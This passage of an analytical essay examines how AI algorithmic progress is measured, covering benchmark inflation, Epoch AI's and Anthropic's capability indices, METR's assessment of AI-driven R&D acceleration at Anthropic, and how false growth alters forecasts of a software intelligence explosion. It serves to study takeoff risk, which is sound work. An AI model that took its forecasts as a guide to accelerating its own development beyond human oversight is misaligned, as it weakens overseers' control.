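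Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score with open models has fallen by a factor of about three each year, which it treats as consistent with the estimates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the two figures measure different things, and that distillation explains most of the fall in price. This matters for takeoff forecasts, because reducing the compute needed for training doesn't by itself let the same computers run more AI researchers.

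Estimates based on prediction loss have the opposite problem of leaving some research out, because they cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute, though each answer takes more compute to produce. If researchers move from pre-training to these later stages, a measure of pre-training alone will show a slowdown that hasn't happened, and if the input still includes those researchers, the estimate of r will be too low. Developers publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training for anyone to make a reliable correction.

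### Prediction loss or benchmark scores?

Measuring progress in compute solves the problem of units, since halving the compute requirement means the same thing at any score and on any test. It also avoids most ceiling effects, because an analyst can set the target in the middle of the range. But if the target is a benchmark score, contamination and practice on similar questions can still distort the estimate. A newer model that has had such practice will reach the score with less compute, and the analyst will mistake this for a better method. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice explained newer models' entire advantage on MMLU at equal compute.

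Score inflation can distort estimates of efficiency more than it distorts the raw scores. For the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. Inflation that lifts a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, the same as multiplying compute by 1.8. If inflation adds that much every year, a true efficiency gain of threefold a year looks like 5.4-fold. If compute also grows fourfold a year, inflation makes the raw score rise 24% too fast in log-odds, but makes efficiency appear to grow 53% too fast on the same scale. The error is larger for efficiency because the analyst subtracts the contribution of compute and attributes the rest of the gain, including the inflation, to better methods.

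Prediction loss is harder to inflate by practising a question format, but it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text, which is why Patel and Han could not use it to compare datasets. The 2024 language-model study warns that testers may have adopted more favourable procedures over time, though it considers the measured gains too large for this to explain. A model that predicts Wikipedia better also isn't necessarily better at research.

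The table shows the main estimates, converted to the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. The published ranges are not all of the same kind.

| Study | Fixed level of performance | Years covered | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
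| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction loss | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Index of 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Index of benchmarks | to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 3.4 | not given |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |

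For language models, the two estimates based on loss are between 2 and 3, and most benchmark estimates are higher. Score inflation could explain part of the gap, but the benchmark estimates also cover later years and include some gains from training after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the current rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and correcting for tuning to benchmarks would probably lower this figure only slightly. The newsletter does not include a measurement of that bias. Researchers could measure it by calculating the saving twice for the same models, first at a fixed score on a public benchmark and then at a fixed score on new, private questions of the same kind.

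## Do combined capability indices solve the problem?

A capability index uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks and many AI models on a single scale. Ho and colleagues used one to estimate sixfold yearly efficiency gains, and their work became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores appear. Such an index can keep rising after its older benchmarks have saturated, so analysts can use it to look for changes in the pace of progress over several years. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's version to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

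### Placing models on one scale

In Epoch AI's formula, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

expected score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the function Erdil and Besiroglu used to keep accuracy between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The log-odds of the score are α_b (C_m − D_b), so they rise linearly with capability, and faster when α_b is larger.

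An invented example with two tests shows how the index compares models that never took the same one.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model 2 | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Model 3 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model 4 | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The capabilities come from four steps:

1. Set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The capabilities of the first three models are then the log-odds of their scores on it, which are 0, 1 and 2.
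2. Compare models 2 and 3 on the new test, where their log-odds are −2 and 0. They are 1 apart in capability but 2 apart in log-odds, so the new test's slope is 2.
3. Model 3 scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty equals model 3's capability, 2.
4. Model 4's log-odds on the new test are 2. Dividing by the slope puts it 1 above the test's difficulty, at 3.

Models 1 and 4 are therefore 3 apart. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for model 4 on the old test and about 2% for model 1 on the new one.

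Slopes differ a lot in practice. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In log-odds, the gain is 2.6 times as large on ARC-AGI. The index converts both gains into 10 points, which is the correction an analyst needs when joining an old benchmark to a new one.

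### The Bayesian version

Real scores never fit the formula exactly. Epoch AI now estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each rather than a single best estimate. It uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, treating a broad range of values as equally likely before looking at the scores. It assumes nothing about how capability depends on release date, developer or compute. This matters because assuming steady progress would make it harder to detect a change of pace.

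The model also allows for noise in the scores. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation around it is

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is a noise level that Epoch AI estimates separately for each benchmark. Near the ceiling this noise shrinks, but the score also responds much less to capability, and the second effect is stronger. A score of 95% therefore carries only about a fifth as much information about capability as a score of 50% on the same test. The index gives saturated tests little weight without anyone having to decide when to drop them. Epoch AI also leaves out any model that has fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

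To fix the units, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Epoch AI's published 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is 3.2 points wide. For Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, it is 6.4 points wide, which equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Fable 5 is further from the two fixed models, and fewer tests are hard enough to measure it well.

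Errors in joining tests also affect many models at once. Suppose model 2 in the example had scored 18% on the new test instead of 12%, which could easily happen by chance if the test has 100 questions. The new test's estimated slope would be 1.5 instead of 2, and model 4's estimated capability would be 3.3 instead of 3. The last step of progress would look a third larger than the one before it. Every later model placed mainly by that test would have the same distortion, so averaging over many of them would not remove it.

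### What the index leaves unrepaired

The index handles missing scores and benchmarks of different difficulty well, but it handles wrong answer keys less well. Its formula assumes that a capable enough model scores 100%, so an analyst would first have to correct each test's ceiling.

Inflation on a single benchmark has a limited effect on a combined index. If one of ten equally informative tests leaks, the index moves by roughly a tenth of the error, and the leaked score is noticeably higher than the model's other results predict. But inflation on all ten tests at once can't be distinguished from higher capability. Suppose wider practice on test formats adds 0.20 to the log-odds of every score each year, enough to raise a score of 50% to 55%. That would add 1.0 index point a year if the tests have ARC-AGI's slope and 2.5 if they have WeirdML's, so 7% to 18% of a measured gain of 14 points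 a year would be false.

An index's growth rate also depends on its mix of tests. If models gain 20 points a year on coding and mathematics tests and 8 on all others, an index that weights the two groups equally rises by about 14 points a year. An index that gives coding and mathematics three-quarters of the weight rises by 17. If test makers gradually shifted from the first mix to the second, the index's yearly gain would grow by about a fifth, even though models were improving no faster in either group.

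Finally, the unit is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 is a gain of 15%, but if Epoch AI had set its two fixed models at 30 and 50, the same rise would be a gain of 67%. To calculate r, an analyst could treat the index as the logarithm of research output and write A = exp(kC), but r is then proportional to k, which the index does not determine. Ho and colleagues had to get their conversion from outside the index, by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute.

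The acceleration ratio avoids most of this difficulty, because k and the choice of fixed models cancel when one yearly gain is divided by another. The ratio is still valid only if a point at 160 represents as much progress as a point at 130. Whether it does depends on the shape of the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose for convenience and nobody has checked against how much research a model can do.

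### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of progress has changed on four metrics: the index itself, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It fits eight kinds of trend to each metric. The slowest is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

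A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the trends by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each trend to the data up to some date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between records because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

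Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and other models gave the best predictions overall. This fit showed a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, compared its finding with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon around October 2024. The timing of the acceleration is therefore more consistent across metrics than its size.

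The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

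Epoch AI's later figures show the best reasoning models improving by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The slower rate is due in large part to one flat year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. A year later, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. Starting the non-reasoning series with Claude 3 Opus would raise its rate to about 11 points a year and reduce the ratio between the two rates from 2.3 to 1.3. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat year may be partly due to measurement error.

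Part of the acceleration also came from using more compute on each answer, which the index counts as capability. Inventing a way to turn extra compute into better answers is research output, but later gains from using more compute are not.

### One model and a new slope

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, AECI combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's own, and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal and public tests, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Internal tests are less likely to leak onto the web, but the people who train the models can see the results, and outsiders can't inspect the questions.

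To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and divides the second slope by the first. This ratio can depend heavily on one model and on where the breakpoint is placed. Anthropic reports that its record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 followed a line of about 13.6 points a year, and that the next, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above that line. If the second line starts on the old trend six months before Mythos Preview and ends at its score, its slope is 25.2 points a year and the ratio is 1.9. If it starts two months before, the same scores give a slope of 48.4 and a ratio of 3.6.

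Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. It did not set a record, so it did not affect the slope ratio. Limiting the data to records makes sense for tracking the best available model, but here it excluded the one result that suggested the old trend was continuing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also cautions that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in compute might explain its result.

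A one-time jump of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at the old pace, while doubling the slope adds another 13.6 points every year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more than public scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

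The assessment compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

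The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other methods can bring the estimated acceleration near zero, as the third row shows, although the interval for the main analysis seems to exclude that.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its earlier pace look too slow and the 1.9 figure too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the others' inflated scores would distort the combined trend. Testing older and newer models from several developers on new, private questions could help decide between these explanations.

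Such a ratio is sensitive to where the series begins. On Epoch AI's public scores, the best reasoning models gained 12.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. From GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 18.2 points a year, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the series starts instead with o1, the next record-holder, the first pace falls to 9.5 points a year and the ratio rises to 1.9. Dropping one model from the start reproduces the whole gap between METR's two figures. This calculation is rough because it uses only the end points, and Epoch AI itself describes the entire reasoning series as a straight line.

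An important part of the evidence came from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a jump at Mythos with progress otherwise unchanged. Adding recent internal models makes a jump alone hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But a jump with a smaller change in slope still fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and the match was good.

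Adding internal models only at the recent end could also create some false acceleration, because developers have a model before they release it. If the older points carry release dates and the newest ones carry earlier, internal dates, the latest progress appears to have taken less time. A gain of 15 points in a year becomes 18 points a year if the final model's date moves two months earlier. Moreover, dprkay suspects that two of the internal points are versions of models that Anthropic also released. If so, they add less independent evidence than two unrelated models would.

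### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

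*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed employee surveys and data on compute and staffing as alternative explanations for the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't follow how METR separated AI's help from the effect of hiring, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

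Training compute is also only part of a developer's compute. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of this research compute to keep up with them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

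and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The exponents roughly explain why. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44%.

Whether to credit the extra compute to AI depends on the question being asked. AI may well have been the reason for buying it. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of computers is fixed, so a forecaster estimating what AI could do in that case should exclude gains that came from more computers. METR might have learned more from a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled the check partway through.

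Cotra infers the productivity of researchers from the speed-up. Better software and more training compute both raise capability, so if only software progress has accelerated, it must have accelerated by more than the total. If each used to contribute half, then for total progress to be x times as fast, software progress must be 2x − 1 times as fast. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments has not accelerated, researchers' output must rise by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up in software.

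| Speed-up in the index | Speed-up in software progress | Implied gain in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8-fold |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23-fold |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 thus corresponds to anything from a slight gain in research labour to a 23-fold gain. If research compute rises by the same factor as labour, as Tadepalli expects, the 7.8-fold gain in the third row falls to 2.8-fold.

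Cotra estimates a gain of four- to ninefold at first and perhaps tenfold now, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement mildly supports a large effect, but people may judge their own productivity poorly, and the calculation can produce almost any figure within METR's range.

### What Anthropic redacted

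Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers advance faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can judge the AECI estimate but not the evidence that METR found more persuasive.

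METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, that it is uncertain how their scores relate to broader real-world ability, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR saw far more than the index and still settled on a speedup of about twofold. Its assessment is therefore good reason to believe that something has sped up at Anthropic, though it is weaker support for the particular number.

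The number still had consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In a report in August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is within the error of such estimates.

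METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Measuring capability in human time

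METR's time horizon is also a kind of index, but its scale is the time people take to complete tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty separately from those scores. METR's unit also has a meaning outside the index, since a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task wherever it comes from. But the horizon isn't a ready measure of research output, because a model that can handle 16-hour tasks does not necessarily do twice as much AI research as one limited to 8-hour tasks. The usual threshold of r = 1 therefore doesn't apply to a growth rate measured in horizons. The horizon also depends on what counts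 as success. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, it was much shorter when success meant approval by the maintainers than when it meant passing the hidden tests.

Models soon became too capable for METR's original tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of those tasks took people eight hours or less. METR therefore introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. But Lee reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 came so close to the top of the new task set that nobody could tell a real acceleration from a statistical artefact.

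Estimates of long horizons are imprecise because they depend on very few tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at half of ten tasks that take people about 16 hours each, and that its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The standard error of its success rate is 16 percentage points, or 0.63 in log-odds. An error of that size would change the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.9, from 16 hours to about 8 or 30. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

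METR revised the series again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's results no longer mark an upper limit.

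For the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but such tasks have no comparable doubling time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, works best where software can check them. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. A forecaster who treats the 3.6-month doubling time as the pace of AI research in general therefore assumes that judgement improves as fast as coding.

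## How far should takeoff forecasts be discounted?

Takeoff forecasters use the record of AI progress in two ways. Some extend a trend to predict when AI will be able to do most AI research. Others estimate r, the returns to research effort, to predict whether progress would then keep speeding up. If the record overstates progress, a trend forecast will be too early, but the error can reverse the conclusion of one based on r.

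### Which measure each forecast uses

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to help date the arrival of superhuman AI programmers. They relied mostly on judgement to estimate how much those programmers would speed up research. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate the time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete projects that take people several months.

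If 30% of the growth in a benchmark trend is false, a predicted wait of 24 months becomes 34 months. A trend forecast also depends on the current level, which cancels out of r. METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions and 50 minutes based on hidden tests. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take more than nine months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

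Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, relies on r, which Erdil and colleagues say he calculated by the naive method. Forethought's 2025 analysis, by Davidson and Daniel Eth, draws on several kinds of software. To estimate r, it gives most weight to the compute needed to train image classifiers to a given accuracy, with the number of researchers as the input.

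*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI might change the economy, also includes returns to software research. It measures AI progress in effective compute and acknowledges that this reduces better algorithms to a single number and ignores differences between small and large training runs.

Chan and colleagues use r to model what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. They take r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, but their starting pace comes from a different series, Ho and colleagues' index of 38 benchmarks.

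### Estimates of r for AI software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software, using the number of people who had published on each topic as the input.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
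| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

These intervals are wide, but they still leave out part of the uncertainty. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for output, so they had to combine it with prior assumptions about λ and β. They also assumed that published authors are the right input. The figure for SAT solvers is especially weak because they inferred the two-year doubling time from a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, which has traditionally doubled in efficiency every two years.

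Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to three fields, using the number of papers as the input. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

They also tried a different input for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In continuous growth rates, staff grew by about 0.85 a year and compute by 1.3, while training compute efficiency grew by 1.1, or threefold a year. They guessed from OpenAI's budget that compute makes up 67% of research spending, and used that share to weight the inputs:

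r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Measuring research input by a laboratory's own resources instead of papers therefore halves r for language models, to just below 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that this measure leaves out academic research, which laboratories use and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise r again.

These figures are also hard to apply to a software intelligence explosion, because only labour would grow. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26%. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the laboratory-based estimate falls to 0.3.

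### What false growth does to r

Let M be measured output and A true output, and suppose that a constant share b of the growth in M is false. A then grows (1 − b) times as fast as M, so in suitable units A = M^(1−b). If the measured data fit the Jones law with exponents β and λ, substituting A for M gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = (1 − b) θ A^(−β/(1−b)) I^λ

The exponent β becomes β/(1 − b) and λ stays the same, so r becomes (1 − b)r. True progress accelerates only if (1 − b)r is above 1, which means that

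b < 1 − 1/r.

The break-even share is 17% for an r of 1.2 and 47% for an r of 1.9. A false share of 6% would lower the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models to 1.

A change of scale also multiplies r by a constant, but it moves the threshold too. False growth adds no research labour, so it leaves the threshold where it is. If measured efficiency doubles but 15% of the growth is false, the same computers can run only 1.8 times as many AI researchers.

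If even a moderate share of measured growth is false, the odds that true progress will accelerate can change considerably. Erdil and colleagues estimate a probability of more than 75% that r is above 1 for computer vision. If 30% of the measured growth were false, the measured r would have to exceed 1.43 for true progress to accelerate. Their median estimate is almost exactly 1.43, so the odds would be about even.

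### Reworking one forecast

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that after full automation, research labour is proportional to software quality A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

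The next table applies the discount to this example. The discounted figures are a new calculation, not Chan and colleagues' own. The first doubling now takes 4.5/(1 − b) months, because true progress also starts more slowly. With d = λ − β/(1 − b), each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the last, and the total time until doublings are ten times as fast is

4.5/(1 − b) × 0.9/(1 − 2^(−d)) months.

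| False share of measured growth | True r | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 17 | 370-fold |
| 10% | 1.25 | 26 | 4,000-fold |
| 15% | 1.18 | 35 | 53,000-fold |
| 20% | 1.11 | 56 | 19 million-fold |
| 25% | 1.04 | 149 | more than 10^18-fold |
| 28% or more | 1 or less | never | |

A false share of 15% doubles the time from 18 months to 36. The slower start accounts for 3 of the extra months, and the other 15 come from returns that diminish faster than they seemed to.

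The last column suggests that a false share well below 28% might be enough to prevent a tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows where those limits are, but software is much more likely to improve 370-fold before reaching them than 19 million-fold.

Progress would continue even with r below 1, but each doubling would take longer than the last. With a false share of 30%, each would take only 3% longer. In Forethought's example, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further.

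The calculation assumes that the false share was constant over the historical record, that λ and β don't change, and that fixed computing power doesn't limit research. It also keeps Chan and colleagues' assumption that full automation starts at today's pace. They estimate that a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, so the pace might well jump at the start. A jump would shorten every time in the table by the same proportion but not change the break-even share.

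The original example also combines two series that imply different rates of progress. The r for language models comes from a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, which researchers estimated from prediction loss. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from benchmark scores and implies a gain of about sixfold a year. If the first doubling took 8.4 months, the loss-based study's estimate, the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months even without a discount.

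### When to lower the central estimate

The table lists the main distortions in measured output. Where possible, it gives the size of each as the share of measured growth that is false, for comparison with the break-even shares above.

| Distortion | Effect on measured r | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the same test set | Raises it | At most 9% on ImageNet and 12% on CIFAR-10 |
| Practice on the test format | Raises it | Up to 100% on MMLU at equal compute |
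| Leaked questions | Raises it | About zero for leading models on GSM8k, unknown for SWE-bench |
| Choosing which model to enter | Raises it, mostly once | No measurement over time |
| Tests that pass unusable code | Raises it | About 29% on SWE-bench Verified, but zero also fits the data |
| Easier testing conditions | Raises it while conditions change | 8 points for one model on SWE-bench Verified |
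| Wrong answer keys | Lowers it near the ceiling, raises it if overcorrected | Large, but depends on the exact ceiling |
| Replacing old benchmarks | Either | No measurement |
| Methods that save more compute at larger scale | Raises it, if hardware will be fixed | About 40% in a worked example |
| Unmeasured gains after pre-training | Lowers it | True r up to twice as high, in Forethought's judgement |
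| New abilities that efficiency doesn't capture | Lowers it | True r perhaps twice as high, in Forethought's judgement |

A distortion is a reason to lower the central estimate of r if we know its direction and someone has measured it on the series the forecast uses. If the direction is unclear, or if the data are also consistent with no effect, it is only a reason to widen the range.

By this standard, score inflation justifies a small cut for computer vision. Recht and colleagues' data on ImageNet, the benchmark used to estimate r, give an upper limit of 9%, which would lower r from 1.44 to 1.31.

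The r for language models needs almost no discount for score inflation, because its output series is prediction loss, which practice on multiple-choice questions barely affects. The MMLU result is a reason to distrust the benchmark-based doubling time of 4.5 months, but it covers only one benchmark, so it isn't enough to determine the correct doubling time. A sensible response is to assume a somewhat slower start and extend the range to 8.4 months.

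A forecaster who calculated r directly from language models' benchmark scores would need a much larger discount. The best measurement available is the 29% from METR's study of maintainers, and a discount of that size would remove all the acceleration from Chan and colleagues' example. But the 29% estimate is so imprecise that it should mainly widen the range.

Savings that grow with scale are a better reason to lower the central estimate, because compute would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. A 40% discount would cut r for language models from 1.9 to about 1.1.

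Davidson makes a similar correction, lowering his estimate from about 3 to 1.7. He replaces the 9-month doubling time for ImageNet with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months because they held performance fixed. This is a 44% discount. However, the 9-month estimate is so uncertain that chance may account for much of the difference.

The efficiency series also miss some gains, which is a reason to raise the estimate of r. Forethought starts from estimates of r mostly between 1 and 4, allows up to a factor of two for improvements after pre-training and perhaps another two for new abilities, and reaches a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are larger than any cut that the evidence on test-set reuse supports. For language models, the known biases don't clearly raise or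 lower the central estimate, but they justify a range that extends above 1 and well below it.

### Larger errors in inputs, compute and the model

Output estimates are uncertain even without score inflation. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion underestimate software progress. Putting its estimate of a tenfold yearly gain into Ho and Whitfill's laboratory-based formula raises r from 0.96 to 2.0, and the ends of that estimate's 80% interval give 0.6 and 3.4.

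Errors in measuring input can be just as large as errors in measuring output. The paper-based and laboratory-based estimates for language models assume roughly the same growth in output, but one gives an r of 1.9 and the other 0.96. An error in output would change r by that much only if half of the measured growth were false.

Limits on computing power may matter even more. For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, r has to exceed 3 if the labour share is one-third, but only 1.8 if it is the 55% that Tadepalli assumes. The central estimate for language models is just above 1.8, so the choice of labour share can determine whether progress is forecast to accelerate, even before any adjustment for score inflation.

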